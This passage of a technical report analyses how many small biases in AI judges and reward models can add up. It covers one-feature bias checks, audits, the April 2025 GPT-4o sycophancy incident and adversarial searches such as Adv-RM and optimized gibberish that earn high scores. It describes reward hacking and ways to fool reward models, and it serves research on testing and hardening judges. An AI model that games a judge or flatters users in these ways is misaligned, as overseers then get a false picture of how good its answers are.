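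A mixture of cue pairs that reinforce each other and pairs that weaken each other wouldn't protect a judge much, because an optimizer keeps whatever combinations score well. It would tend to find the cues that reinforce each other and drop the ones that interfere. Someone who tested random combinations instead would see the two kinds of pairs roughly cancel, and might conclude that effects add.

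## What a one-feature-at-a-time bias check can and cannot show

Premise 4, that bias checks look at one feature at a time, describes current practice well. The tester rewrites a set of answers to change one feature, such as bold text, and averages the changes in score. If the average is smaller than a threshold τ (tau), the judge passes and the tester moves on to the next feature.

One-feature-at-a-time checks are good at finding large biases. They also identify the feature responsible and the direction of the bias, both of which a developer needs to know to fix the problem. But the argument that small biases can add up to a large one concerns judges that pass these checks.

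### What a pass guarantees

If a judge passes for n features, and the measurements are exact, then none of the n sensitivities is larger than τ in either direction. If the effects add, an optimizer that moves every feature by one standard deviation gains

|s₁| + |s₂| + … + |sₙ| ≤ nτ

A judge can therefore pass the check on 100 features with τ = 0.1 and still give a total bonus of up to 10 standard deviations of quality. The judge with 100 sensitivities of 0.05 passes every check easily, but an optimizer can still gain 5.0 standard deviations.

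The check can rank two judges in the wrong order because it limits the largest sensitivity, while an optimizer's gain depends on the sum of all the sensitivities. A judge with one sensitivity of 0.2 and 99 of zero fails the check, although an optimizer gains only 0.2 from it.

nτ is an upper bound, and most judges that pass are probably well below it. Many of their sensitivities may be close to zero, and overlap between features and the drift penalty limit how much of the sum an optimizer can exploit. A tester who wants to guarantee a smaller total can lower τ, but shifts small enough to give a useful guarantee are very hard to measure. For 100 features to add no more than 0.5, for example, τ can be at most 0.005.

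### How many pairs a check needs

Rewriting an answer never changes only the intended feature. A sentence comes out slightly clearer or clumsier, and the score moves for that reason too. Suppose these accidental effects give the paired differences a standard deviation of 1, as much as quality itself varies. To detect an average shift of s with 80% probability, while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm, a tester needs about

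N = ((1.96 + 0.84) · (standard deviation) / s)²

pairs. For s = 0.05, that is about 3,100 pairs.

Someone who runs 100 such tests on an unbiased judge should expect about five false alarms. The standard remedy is to divide the 5% risk among the 100 tests, which changes the 1.96 in the formula to 3.48. Each feature then needs about 7,500 pairs, or 750,000 for all 100.

Now suppose the tester changes all 100 features at once, each in the direction the judge favours. If the effects add, the shift is 5.0. The accidental effects add up too, but if they are independent, their standard deviation grows only to √100 = 10. The same formula then gives about 32 pairs.

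| Check | Shift to detect | Standard deviation of the differences | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature, a single test | 0.05 | 1 | 3,100 |
| One feature, corrected for 100 tests | 0.05 | 1 | 7,500 per feature |
| All 100 together, independent accidents | 5.0 | 10 | 32 |
| All 100 together, accidents correlated at 0.1 | 5.0 | 33 | 340 |
| All 100 together, fully correlated accidents | 5.0 | 100 | 3,100 |

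Even in the worst row, the joint check needs no more pairs than a test of one feature. It needs this few only if the tester already knows the direction of the judge's bias on each feature (*Ways to test and limit the combined effect* covers how to find out). The standard deviation of 1 is also an assumption. A program that strips out bold marks leaves the words alone, so the differences may vary much less. With a standard deviation of 0.3, a one-feature test needs about 280 pairs.

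As a bias spreads over more features, the number of pairs needed grows faster for one-feature tests than for the joint check. If the same total of 5.0 comes from 200 features instead of 100, the judge's sensitivity to each feature halves. Each one-feature test then needs four times as many pairs, and there are twice as many tests, while the joint check needs only twice as many pairs.

Published benchmarks are far smaller than these figures require. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents JudgeBiasBench, which tests twelve biases with 291 to 500 pairs each. For most of the writing-style biases, a language model removed the feature from the better answer and added it to the worse one. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then checked whether the better answer was still better, and the researchers discarded the pairs that failed. This filter removes pairs in which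 the rewriting changed which answer was better, but it also removes any pair in which the feature led Gemini to prefer the worse answer, so the benchmark may lose some of its most effective cases.

With 300 pairs and differences that have a standard deviation of 1, a test has a 14% chance of detecting a sensitivity of 0.05. Correcting for 100 tests lowers that chance to about 0.5%. The 95% confidence interval around a measured shift of zero runs from −0.11 to +0.11. A tester can report that the check found no significant bias, but can't claim that the bias is below 0.05 unless the entire interval lies between −0.05 and +0.05.

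JudgeBiasBench counts verdicts instead of measuring shifts in score. Its main figure is the share of originally correct verdicts that become wrong after rewriting. For Skywork-Reward-V2 built on Llama 3.1 8B, one of the best reward models, this share was 11.4% over all nine biases that apply to reward models (3,004 pairs in total). The rewriting made 288 correct verdicts wrong, but it also made 243 wrong verdicts correct, and the difference was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056). Some of the 11.4% is therefore probably due to accidents of rewriting. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much weaker judge, 1,087 correct verdicts became wrong and 118 wrong ones became correct, which leaves no doubt about a bias.

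A tester can learn more from one-feature checks by pooling their measurements. Suppose the tester has 500 pairs for each of 100 features. The tester divides each measured shift by its standard error, squares the result and adds up the 100 squares. For an unbiased judge with independent measurement errors, the total averages 100 and exceeds 124 only 5% of the time. For the judge with 100 sensitivities of 0.05, it averages about 225. The pooled data can therefore show that many small biases exist even if almost every individual test detects no bias.

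Adding the absolute values of the measured shifts is a much worse idea. With 500 pairs per feature, random error alone gives each measured shift an average size of about 0.036, so an unbiased judge would appear to have a total bias of 3.6.

### Interactions are a separate gap

The effects so far have been additive, but a one-feature check can also miss an effect that exists only in combinations, however much data it uses. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives an example from research on discrimination. In a population split evenly and independently by race (black or white) and gender, a classifier accepts every black man and every white woman and rejects everyone else. It accepts half of each race and half of each gender, so it looks fair on each feature separately, even though it rejects every black woman.

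Checking one feature at a time can miss a bias that depends on two features together. Suppose a judge adds 0.5 to the score of an answer that is confident with bold text or hedged without it, and subtracts 0.5 from any other answer. Adding bold text then raises the score of a confident answer by 1 and lowers the score of a hedged one by 1. If half the test answers are confident and half have bold text, the average shift is zero for both features. An optimizer can still gain by writing confident answers with bold text.

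In the judge with 100 small biases, by contrast, every feature has an average shift of 0.05, which a tester with enough pairs would find. In the judge with the interaction, the individual differences hint at it because they cluster around +1 and −1 instead of zero. A tester who reports only averages will miss this, but will see it immediately after splitting the results by tone.

The worst combination is also much harder to find when features interact. If effects add, the tester only has to measure the sign of each sensitivity, which takes 100 measurements for 100 features. With interactions, any of the roughly 10³⁰ combinations of 100 yes-or-no features could be the worst. Kearns and colleagues point out that the main obstacle is computation rather than data. The number of examples needed to estimate how every group is treated grows only in proportion to the number of attributes, but they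 proved that finding the unfairly treated groups is as hard as a learning problem for which no fast method is guaranteed to work, even when simple "and" rules define the groups.

Ordinary learning methods can often find biased combinations of features anyway. On data about 1,994 American communities, Kearns and colleagues used linear regression to search for unfairly treated groups defined by weighted combinations of 18 attributes, and trained a classifier to treat them more equally. They also found that standard training on real data can produce classifiers that treat such groups unfairly. For AI judges, the nearest evidence is Hwang and colleagues' finding that persuasive cues reinforced one another. Most of those cues also had an effect on their own, so a one-feature check would not have missed them completely.

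### An audit of five reward models

The audit by Fein and colleagues illustrates what one-feature checks find in practice. They tested three reward models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, one from the Allen Institute for AI, and an older OpenAssistant model built on DeBERTa, a small network.

To test for length bias, the researchers had a language model solve each of a set of school mathematics problems many times. They kept one correct solution of about 171 words and one incorrect solution of about 184 words for each problem, and the model then padded the correct solution to about 477 words. An unbiased judge should prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often whether or not the correct one is padded. The last column gives the results after a correction described below.

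| Reward model | Correct solution preferred, concise | Correct solution preferred, padded | Padded, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |

The older model couldn't tell right solutions from wrong ones of similar length, and it preferred longer solutions. The four newer models over-correct and are biased against longer solutions, which is why the Allen Institute's model lost 25 percentage points on padded solutions. A check only for a preference for longer answers would have passed all four.

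Even the direction of the measured length bias depends on the test. On the varied answers in the RewardBench 2 benchmark, the same four models gave higher scores to longer answers, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.47. The longer answers there may have been better, or the models may treat mathematics differently from other subjects, but the correlations alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

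Opening a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" caused an average loss of 22.6 percentage points, but the loss varied widely, from 9.4 points (DeBERTa) to 30.6 points (the smallest Skywork model). These effects are very large for a few words that leave the answer itself unchanged.

The position of the correct option in the question also affected accuracy, even though reward models score each answer separately. When the question listed several options in a sentence, the older model was more accurate if the correct one came last, and the newer ones were generally more accurate if it came first. For the Skywork model built on Llama, the accuracy gap between first and last place was 24.3 points on mathematics problems but zero on BigBench, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, so testing only on BigBench would have missed a serious position bias.

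The check for agreement with the user began with questions that each reward model could answer correctly. After the researchers added a sentence in which the user suggested a wrong answer, the models preferred that answer between 24% and 63% of the time. The Allen Institute's model, which is otherwise strong, did so 58% of the time.

The last test, for writing style, is the closest to the weak cues in the argument. Fein and colleagues took 4,800 answers and measured the probability that ten language models assigned to each. If one model assigns an answer a much higher probability than the others do, the answer is, roughly, written in that model's style. The correlation between this measure and the reward averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, which is about 1% of the variance in how the reward models ranked the answers. The correlations were larger for Qwen2.5-7B, whose style all five reward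 models favoured. They ranged from 0.18 to 0.37, and the largest accounts for about 14% of the variance.

With so many answers, the uncertainty in each correlation was only 0.02 to 0.03, so the researchers could distinguish even correlations of 0.04 from zero. But they did not rewrite any answers for this test, so a judge that scored answers only on quality would show the same correlation if Qwen2.5-7B assigned higher probabilities to good answers than the other models did. The ten measures also overlap, since each compares one model with the other nine.

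### Removing one bias at a time

Fein and colleagues corrected the biases inside the reward model, without retraining it. For length, they averaged the internal summary h over many padded solutions, did the same for the concise ones, and subtracted one average from the other. Scaled to length 1, the difference is a list of numbers p that points from "concise" to "padded". The correction replaces h by

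h − (p·h)p

This removes the part of h along p and leaves the rest unchanged. With a linear head, the score w·h + b changes by −(p·h)(w·p), which removes exactly what this direction had contributed.

As the table shows, the correction recovered most of the accuracy that the newer models had lost on padded solutions, except in the Skywork model built on Llama. It worked even better on the penalty for uncertainty, which shrank to between −3.6 and 1.8 points across the models. The corrected models also responded to hedging more sensibly. Before the correction, the Skywork model built on Llama almost always preferred the direct wording on a test of general knowledge. Afterwards, it did so 65% of the time on questions it could answer, but only 34% of the time on questions it got wrong. Position bias shrank in some models and hardly changed in others.

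The correction worked poorly on agreement with the user. In the Allen Institute's model, on BigBench, it reduced agreement with wrong suggestions only from 55% to 52%. On questions that the model had got wrong by itself, it cut agreement with correct suggestions from 78% to 20%. To see whether h distinguishes the two kinds of agreement, the researchers trained simple classifiers to tell, from h alone, whether the model was agreeing with a right or a wrong suggestion. These scored between 0.49 and 0.77, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, whereas classifiers for length scored up to 1.00. The low scores suggest that the correction worked poorly because there is no single direction for wrongful agreement that a developer could remove without also removing the useful kind. Writing style had no single removable direction either.

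Several corrections applied together reduced average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. But in one Skywork model, the uncertainty correction alone shrank the average score gap between good and bad answers from 20.2 to 5.2. Accuracy does not measure this change of scale, which affects training about as much as making the drift penalty four times as strong.

Lamparth and colleagues proved more generally that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the pressure onto another bias or makes the optimized answers worse. This holds even if the testers know the true quality of every test answer, because the outcome also depends on the model that the judge will train, and the test answers may contain no information about that model.

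Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.1 to both length and confidence, and λ in the shift formula is 0.5. In one model's answers, length and confidence correlate at −0.5, so training raises confidence by (0.1 − 0.05)/0.5 = 0.1 standard deviations. If a developer removes the judge's length bias, the rise doubles to 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. In a second model's answers, the two features are uncorrelated, and confidence rises by 0.2 with or without the correction. A check on fixed test answers gives the same result in both cases because the judge is the same.

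A published correction for length bias failed in a related way. It fits a curve to the relation between length and score across all prompts. On the researchers' test answers, it cut the average correlation between the two from 0.316 to 0.037, so the judges appeared to be fixed. But best-of-N selection compares answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the average correlation was 0.10 in absolute value before the correction and 0.116 after, and all four newer models now favoured shorter answers. The method by Fein and colleagues reduced the within-prompt correlation to about 0.04.

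Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases, and none reported enough to show that a bias had been removed rather than moved elsewhere. Twelve measured an improvement in the optimized answers without tracking what happened to other biases. In five, including two that Lamparth and colleagues retested, true quality fell in at least one setting.

### Features that nobody listed

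A tester can only check features that someone has thought of. JudgeBiasBench extends the usual list with invented citations, emotional tone, needless numerical detail and claims that most people prefer one of the answers. It also places statements of identity, such as "I am a woman", before the better answer. Among the seven reward models that Zhou and colleagues tested, a statement about race turned between 18% and 55% of correct verdicts into wrong ones. Few testers who began with length and formatting would think to check for this. A judge's general accuracy also didn't show how vulnerable it was to these features. Two reward models each judged about 83% of unaltered pairs correctly, but the added features overturned 11.4% of one model's correct verdicts and 23.3% of the other's.

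Automatic methods try to find features that no person has suggested. *BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) starts from seven known biases. A language model writes these into the worse answer in each pair, and the judge under test compares the pairs and explains its verdicts. Where the judge is wrong, it has to explain its reasoning further, and the language model searches these explanations for new biases. The language model then rewrites a separate set of answers to show each candidate bias. If the judge makes more errors on the rewritten set than on the original, the bias joins the list and the search starts again.

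This search found between 14 and 48 biases per judge, with fewer in stronger judges. It counted any increase in errors as a bias, however small, so a candidate with no effect would pass about half the time by chance. Many of the biases may also reflect a preference for longer answers. For one judge, the rewriting raised the error rate from 24.9% to 46.4%, but only to 27.9% when the researchers cut the rewritten answers back to their original length. Cutting an answer also removes some of its content, so this comparison may understate the other biases.

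The number of biases a check finds also depends on how much data it uses. When Lai and colleagues ran a single round on a quarter of a dataset, they found 12 biases in the judge Mistral-7B. With the full dataset, they found 27. The counts for two other judges rose from 11 to 21 and from 14 to 22. We would expect this if judges have many weak biases that only a larger sample can reveal, but more data also gives useless candidates more chances to pass.

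In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) have a language model propose biases, test them on the reward model and refine the best ones over several rounds. They found that a leading Skywork model often wrongly favours answers with redundant spaces or made-up content. They also planted artificial biases to see whether the search would find them, which is one of the few ways to estimate how much a search misses.

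A third method trains a language model to explain the scores. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) checks whether adding the feature named in each explanation to the lower-scoring answer raises its score, and whether removing that feature from the higher-scoring answer lowers its score. Even after training, only 38% to 48% of the explanations passed both tests, so a plausible account of why a judge preferred an answer is often wrong.

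From just 50 pairs of answers, He and colleagues identified six potential biases in a reward model built on Mistral 7B, including a preference for precise statements of uncertainty such as "80–90% confidence". But the models that Fein and colleagues tested penalised "I'm not entirely sure". A check that treats "uncertainty" as one feature could combine wording that judges reward with wording that they penalise, and the average effect might be near zero.

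These methods add features to the list, but they still test each one separately. If a tester adds another 100 features and keeps the same τ, the ceiling nτ on the combined effect of all the features doubles.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A well-known failure at OpenAI resembles, in some ways, the problem of small biases adding up. On April 25, 2025, the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

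According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company normally tests many small training changes separately, then combines them into one model and evaluates it before release. The update discussed there combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data, among others. Each had looked beneficial alone, but in OpenAI's early assessment, they may together have made the model sycophantic. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

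The parallel is only partial, because the argument concerns many surface features of an answer that raise one score, while here several changes to training strengthened one trait. OpenAI also gives no measurements of how much each change contributed, so outsiders cannot tell whether the effects added up, reinforced each other, or came mostly from the new reward.

OpenAI evaluated the combined model, and the results looked good because none of its launch tests measured sycophancy. A check for sycophancy alone might well have caught the problem. The case is therefore better evidence about features missing from the list of checks than about many small biases that each pass a check.

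A small user trial didn't reveal the model's sycophancy, because the people who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, although nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. The company released the update anyway, and later called that the wrong decision.

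## What direct searches against reward models have found

A direct search for poor answers with high scores can exploit whatever the judge rewards, alone or in combination, so it doesn't need a list of features to check. If the search succeeds, the judge has a large error, but it takes further work to find out whether that error is the sum of many small sensitivities or comes from a few large ones.

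### How Adv-RM finds poor answers with high scores

Training a language model to score well on a reward model is a weak way to look for bad answers, because the answers may stay good. Bukharin and colleagues use two reward models in their method, Adv-RM. One is the target, and low scores from the other serve as a sign of poor quality. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, writes answers, and reinforcement learning pushes it to increase

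(target's score) − λ · (second model's score)

as long as the target's score is above its average for ordinary answers to the same prompt. Any answer below that threshold gets a large fixed penalty instead. Bukharin and colleagues scaled both scores to a standard deviation of 1 and tried λ at 8, 10 and 12. With λ = 10, once an answer is above the threshold, lowering the second model's score by 0.1 is worth as much as raising the target's score by 1. Adv-RM therefore doesn't look for the highest possible score. It looks for answers that one reward model places above average and another places very low.

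Measuring an attack's success requires knowing which answers are really poor, so in a synthetic setting, Bukharin and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to stand in for true quality. They trained two smaller reward models on its preferences and attacked one of them. Under their standard criterion, an attack succeeds if it produces two answers that the target ranks in the wrong order. This can happen by chance when the answers are nearly equal, so they added a strict criterion that requires the target to score an answer above average when the answer's true quality is at least 1.96 standard deviations below average. On a bell curve, that is the worst 2.5% of ordinary answers (the paper gives 5%, which counts both tails).

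They compared Adv-RM with four simpler searches on 128 test prompts:

| Search | Success, standard criterion | Success, strict criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Adv-RM | 100% | 100% |
| Ordinary training, continued for too long | 7.6% | 1.3% |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 18.8% | 0% |
| Rewriting in another style | 0% | 0% |
| Using an answer to a different prompt | 0% | 0% |

On the training prompts, Adv-RM succeeded 99% of the time by the standard criterion and 93% by the strict one. The strict success rate fell to 16% when Adv-RM's reward gave the two reward models equal weight, and to zero when it had no threshold.

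The researchers then attacked three real reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench, a widely used benchmark. People and two prompted judges decided whether the attacked model had ranked the answers wrongly.

| Target | Adv-RM, judged by people | Adv-RM, judged by DeepSeek-R1 | Adv-RM, judged by Llama 405B | Synonyms, judged by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Gemma 27B | 100% | 99% | 99% | 20% |
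| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 83% | 71% | 24% | 13% |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 79% | 76% | 82% | 18% |

The paper's summary figure of over 80% is therefore slightly too high for the largest model, but the difference is well within the margin of error because there were only 50 human judgments per method. The 24% from Llama is an outlier. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that some adversarial answers also fooled the prompted judges.

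The searches found a different weakness in each reward model. The Skywork model could give high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt. Llama-Nemotron 70B could reward long answers with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron-4 340B could reward answers without punctuation. A reward model can evidently do well on a benchmark and still make errors this large.

### What Adv-RM can and can't reveal about small biases

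Some of these errors may not involve a bonus. Suppose that removing all punctuation lowers an answer's quality by two standard deviations but barely changes the reward model's score. The answer still scores above average, so the attack succeeds even though no feature has added points. The argument from small biases is about unwanted bonuses, whereas Adv-RM also finds defects that a judge fails to penalize.

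Adv-RM also penalizes biases that both reward models share. If each adds 0.05 for bold text and λ is 10, adding bold text changes the training reward by 0.05 − 10 × 0.05 = −0.45. Reward models trained on the same data probably share many of their weak cues, so the search penalizes some of the features that matter most to the argument. In the synthetic setting, the target learned from the preferences of the model that stands in for true quality, so any bias it copied from that model counts as quality rather than bias.

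The same design makes it hard to interpret how poorly the attacks transferred. Bukharin and colleagues found weak transfer for the Skywork model and none between the two Nemotron models. Poor transfer would normally suggest that the attacks didn't exploit weak cues that all judges learn, but Llama-Nemotron 70B was the second reward model in the attacks on the other two, so the search had selected answers that it scored low.

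### Why small edits mostly failed

Neither synonyms nor style changes ever met the strict criterion. At first glance, this seems to count against the simple picture, in which a judge has many tiny sensitivities that many tiny edits should be able to exploit.

However, the strict criterion is a poor test of the combined bias because it requires a terrible answer, and replacing words with synonyms can hardly move an ordinary answer into the worst few percent. If changes to formatting and tone made an answer score five standard deviations too high without changing its quality, they would clearly show the combined bias, but the criterion would count them as a failed attack.

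The simpler searches were also weak optimizers. The synonym search, TextFooler, generated dozens of variants of each answer and kept those that raised the target's score most. The style search, StyleAdv, had a language model rewrite the answer in one of five styles, including Shakespearean English and biblical prose. There is no reason to expect any of the five to match the combination of features that a reward model favours. The synonym search still succeeded on 19% of the test prompts under the standard criterion, but some of those cases may be near-ties that went the wrong way by chance.

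Ordinary training is closer to what the argument describes. Bukharin and colleagues continued it for three times the number of steps that gave the best results. The answers were often still good, with minor quirks such as excessive formatting, which is roughly what we would expect if a model had collected many small bonuses. So few of the answers counted as successful attacks because they were often still good.

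A search can also work through many small choices if the reward model's score guides each one. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) looked for good answers that a reward model scores too low. At each step until the answer is complete, a model trained to write good answers proposes its most likely next words, and the search picks the one that lowers the score most while keeping the text fluent. No single choice is unusual, but the finished answer can score below one that people had rejected, even when Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 still rate it as good.

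Random edits, and rewrites aimed at attributes named in advance, could find bad answers with high scores but largely failed to find good answers with low scores. This is what one would expect if small effects add up only when something selects their direction. But Pathmanathan and Huang did not measure how much each word contributed to the drop in score, so a few word choices may have caused most of it.

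### Retraining on the answers found

Adv-RM's attacks succeed so often that Bukharin and colleagues could use them as training data without human labels. In each round, they added about 1,000 pairs to the original preference data. The rejected answer in each pair came from Adv-RM, and the chosen answer was an ordinary one with an above-average score. They then trained a new reward model from scratch and attacked it again. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

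When they trained language models against the new reward model, the answers kept improving for two to three times as many steps as before. In the synthetic setting, the best quality reached was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was delayed reward hacking. The RewardBench score rose only slightly, from 83.3 to 84.0. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the results worse, perhaps because the pairs were too similar. The procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training.

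The flaws could be repaired with so little data whether they were a few large ones or many small biases. If a rejected answer has 100 favoured features at once, a single training pair lowers all 100 weights. A few such pairs can therefore correct a bias that would take thousands of ordinary pairs to detect feature by feature.

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a model to reply to patients in counselling conversations, using a reward model that had learned from the preferences of clinical psychologists. The reward model's scores kept rising during training, but the trained model's results on MindEval, an independent benchmark of mental health support, peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. In a parallel run, a language model identified 20 habits that the reward model seemed to encourage, such as asking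 several questions at once.

The researchers then built about 15,000 new pairs in which the rejected reply had at least one of these habits and the chosen reply had none. They added these to the original 30,000 or so pairs and trained a new reward model, which was about as accurate as the old one on test data (78.6% and 78.5%). But training against the new model led to reward hacking again, mostly with different habits.

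The two results conflict less than they seem to. Bukharin and colleagues delayed reward hacking and stopped one kind of attack, but they didn't show that the new reward model was safe to optimize indefinitely. The new habits in the counselling experiment suggest that a reward model has more exploitable features than one training run uses. It may have hundreds of weak ones or a few dozen strong ones.

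### Gibberish that outscores good answers

The most extreme errors come from gibberish. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) tested a reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series that ranked first on RewardBench 2. Optimized gibberish averaged +33.6 and +43.8 in two versions of their search, while answers written by GPT-5 averaged +17.5. Random tokens (words or pieces of words) averaged −3.4, so the reward model doesn't score nonsense highly in general. As with images, chosen changes have a much larger effect than arbitrary ones. A second reward model, built on Qwen3 8B, showed the same pattern at lower scores.

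Zhang and colleagues also checked how the score depends on length. They cut the gibberish off at intervals of 256 tokens and scored what was left. The shortest pieces scored below zero, and longer ones fluctuated at modest positive values. The average was only about +7 at 1,792 tokens but above +30 at the full 2,048. The score would have climbed steadily if each part of the text had added a similar small amount.

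The last eighth of the text added more than 20 points, but it would have added only about 4 if the score had risen steadily. This is strong evidence that these scores are not a plain sum of small contributions from each token.

The cause of the jump is less clear. The search scored only complete texts, so it did not select for texts whose beginnings also score well. Since a reward model computes its score at the final token, the ending may matter more than the rest. The jump could also come from patterns that work only in combination, or only beyond a certain length. Scoring the last 256 tokens alone, or deleting blocks from the middle, would help distinguish these explanations, but Zhang and colleagues report only cuts from the end. They did this analysis for one version of the search and one reward model.

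The finding also has limited bearing on ordinary surface features. Gibberish has no tone, hedging or sensible headings, and is unlike anything in the preference data. The effects of these features on a judge's score could be additive in readable answers even if the judge behaves very differently on gibberish.

### Undoing the changes one at a time

A more direct test starts with a high-scoring poor answer and undoes its changes one by one, recording the score after each step. Suppose the answer scores 5 points too high. If 100 changes contribute equally, each step lowers the score by 0.05 and the plot of scores is a straight line. If one change contributes most of the excess, the score drops sharply when that change is undone. A reward model normally returns the same score for the same text, so a drop of 0.05 is visible in a single answer. The tester should repeat the test in several random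 orders, because if two changes raise the score only together, whichever is undone first removes the whole bonus.

No published study appears to include such a plot for answers found by Adv-RM. The test also requires an ordinary version of the answer to return to, which is easy to produce when the only change is missing punctuation but doesn't exist when the answer is gibberish.

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) did something similar, but undid all the wording at once. It studied process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of only the whole answer. On ordinary solutions, style changes had little effect on scores. Rephrasing lowered the score from a 7-billion-parameter Skywork model by an average of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, and padding lowered it by 0.03. A one-feature check with a threshold of 0.05 would have passed both.

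They then trained a small language model on competition problems, with a 1.5-billion-parameter version of the Skywork model as the only source of reward. The average score on new problems rose from 0.246 to 0.641, while accuracy on the training problems never exceeded about 4%. When the researchers rephrased the trained model's solutions without changing the mathematics, the average fell to 0.472, so wording accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395-point gain (43%). The rest of the gain remained after rephrasing, but little of it can reflect better mathematics when accuracy was this low.

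Rephrasing lowered the scores of optimized solutions about eight times as much as those of ordinary ones, although the two measurements come from different sizes of the reward model. We would expect this if training had collected many details of wording that the reward model favours, each too weak to notice in ordinary text. But rephrasing changes every detail at once, so a single stock phrase in every solution could produce the same drop. Rephrasing one sentence at a time would distinguish between these explanations.

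Tiwari and colleagues also searched for strings of tokens that raise the score of wrong solutions. On new problems, strings of 1, 50 and 100 tokens raised the scores given by the 1.5-billion-parameter model by 0.03, 0.22 and 0.62. The longest strings consisted mostly of mathematical connectors such as "therefore" and formatting marks. Here the gain does grow with the number of cues, as the argument predicts, but the evaluation used only eight solutions. Each length also had its own search, so the longer strings were not built by adding tokens to the shorter ones. Scores from the 7-billion-parameter version rose by at most 0.07, and those from a reward model in the Qwen family barely rose.

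### Signs of a few large biases

The Qwen model failed in a much simpler way when Tiwari and colleagues trained a language model against it. Within 100 training steps, the language model learned to answer every problem with one sentence saying that it would solve the problem step by step. These answers got a perfect score without solving anything, because the reward model looks for the first mistake in a solution, and a solution that makes no mathematical claims has no mistakes. This failure doesn't require small biases to add up. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports a similar case that also appears to involve one large sensitivity. Some judges accepted as correct up to 80% of empty replies as short as a colon or "Thought process:".

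The experiments by Baldo and colleagues show both patterns. By the end of ordinary training, the average counselling reply had more than four of the 20 habits, almost three times as many as at the start. About 60% of replies began with "Okay", up from almost none. The optimizer had moved several features together. But when the researchers trained another model to write short stories, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. That looks more like one strong preference for a theme. The researchers did not measure how much each habit added to the score in either task.

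Large biases of this kind also appear in matched pairs of answers. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that pairs each good answer with a flawed version of similar length and structure. One 3-billion-parameter reward model preferred the good answer in 100% of pairs for one type of flaw, but in only 21% when the flawed version left out appropriate hedges. A test for hedging alone would find that bias.

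### Counting the features behind an error

The third test is to compute the effective number of features. A result near 1 would mean the error is essentially one bias, while a result in the dozens would support the argument that many small biases add up to a large one. Nobody appears to have published this number for a real reward model.

The closest attempt is by Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*. They reconstructed the reward behind a language model's training by comparing its answers before and after. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits another network's internal activity into many separate features, to write the reconstructed score as a weighted sum. Finally, they looked for features that contributed unusually much to the scores of known bad answers. They found 22 such features behind excessive length:

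| Family | Features |
|---|---|
| Wordy elaboration | 8 |
| Repeating the same point | 6 |
| Unnecessary caveats | 5 |
| Padding with lists | 3 |

For excessive caution, they found 19 features in three families: refusal phrases, hedging and references to safety.

The effective number of features can't be calculated from these counts, because the published summary gives neither the size of each contribution nor the correlations between them. For 22 equally strong features, it would be 22 if all of them were independent, and 22² / (8² + 6² + 5² + 3²) ≈ 3.6 if the features in each family always rose and fell together but the families were independent. The count of 22 also depends partly on the method, since an autoencoder with room for more features might split some of them further.

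Liu and colleagues removed directions from inside the reward model. They took the difference in the internal summary h between flawed and good answers and split it into a part related to general style and a remainder. Across eight reward models, removing only the style part lowered the preference for good answers by 0.8 percentage points on average, removing only the remainder raised it by 5.3, and removing the full difference raised it by 16.7. They conclude that reward hacking comes from directions that interact, not from independent biases.

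But these figures measure how many pairs are ranked correctly, which makes them a poor test of whether effects add. If two corrections each closed just over half the score gap in a wrongly ranked pair, neither alone would fix the ranking but both together would, even with no interaction between them.

Counting directions inside a reward model can also mislead, because with a linear head the score always rises fastest along a single direction, given by the head's weights w. A shift along w may correspond to 100 small changes in the text or to one large one. The argument about judges requires a count of features that a writer can change separately. To get that count, a researcher would have to measure how sensitive the reward model is to each feature and how the features vary together in ordinary answers. Applying the same measurements to answers that an optimizer has found would then show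 which features account for their excess score.

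## Ways to test and limit the combined effect

Once developers have measured a judge's sensitivities, they can test the combined effect directly and then try to reduce it.

### How to run a joint check

A joint check has four steps.

1. On one set of answers, estimate whether the judge rewards or penalizes each feature.
2. On a fresh set, rewrite every answer so that all the features move in the directions the judge favours.
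3. Ask people to compare the rewritten answers with the originals, without telling them which is which, to confirm that quality has not changed.
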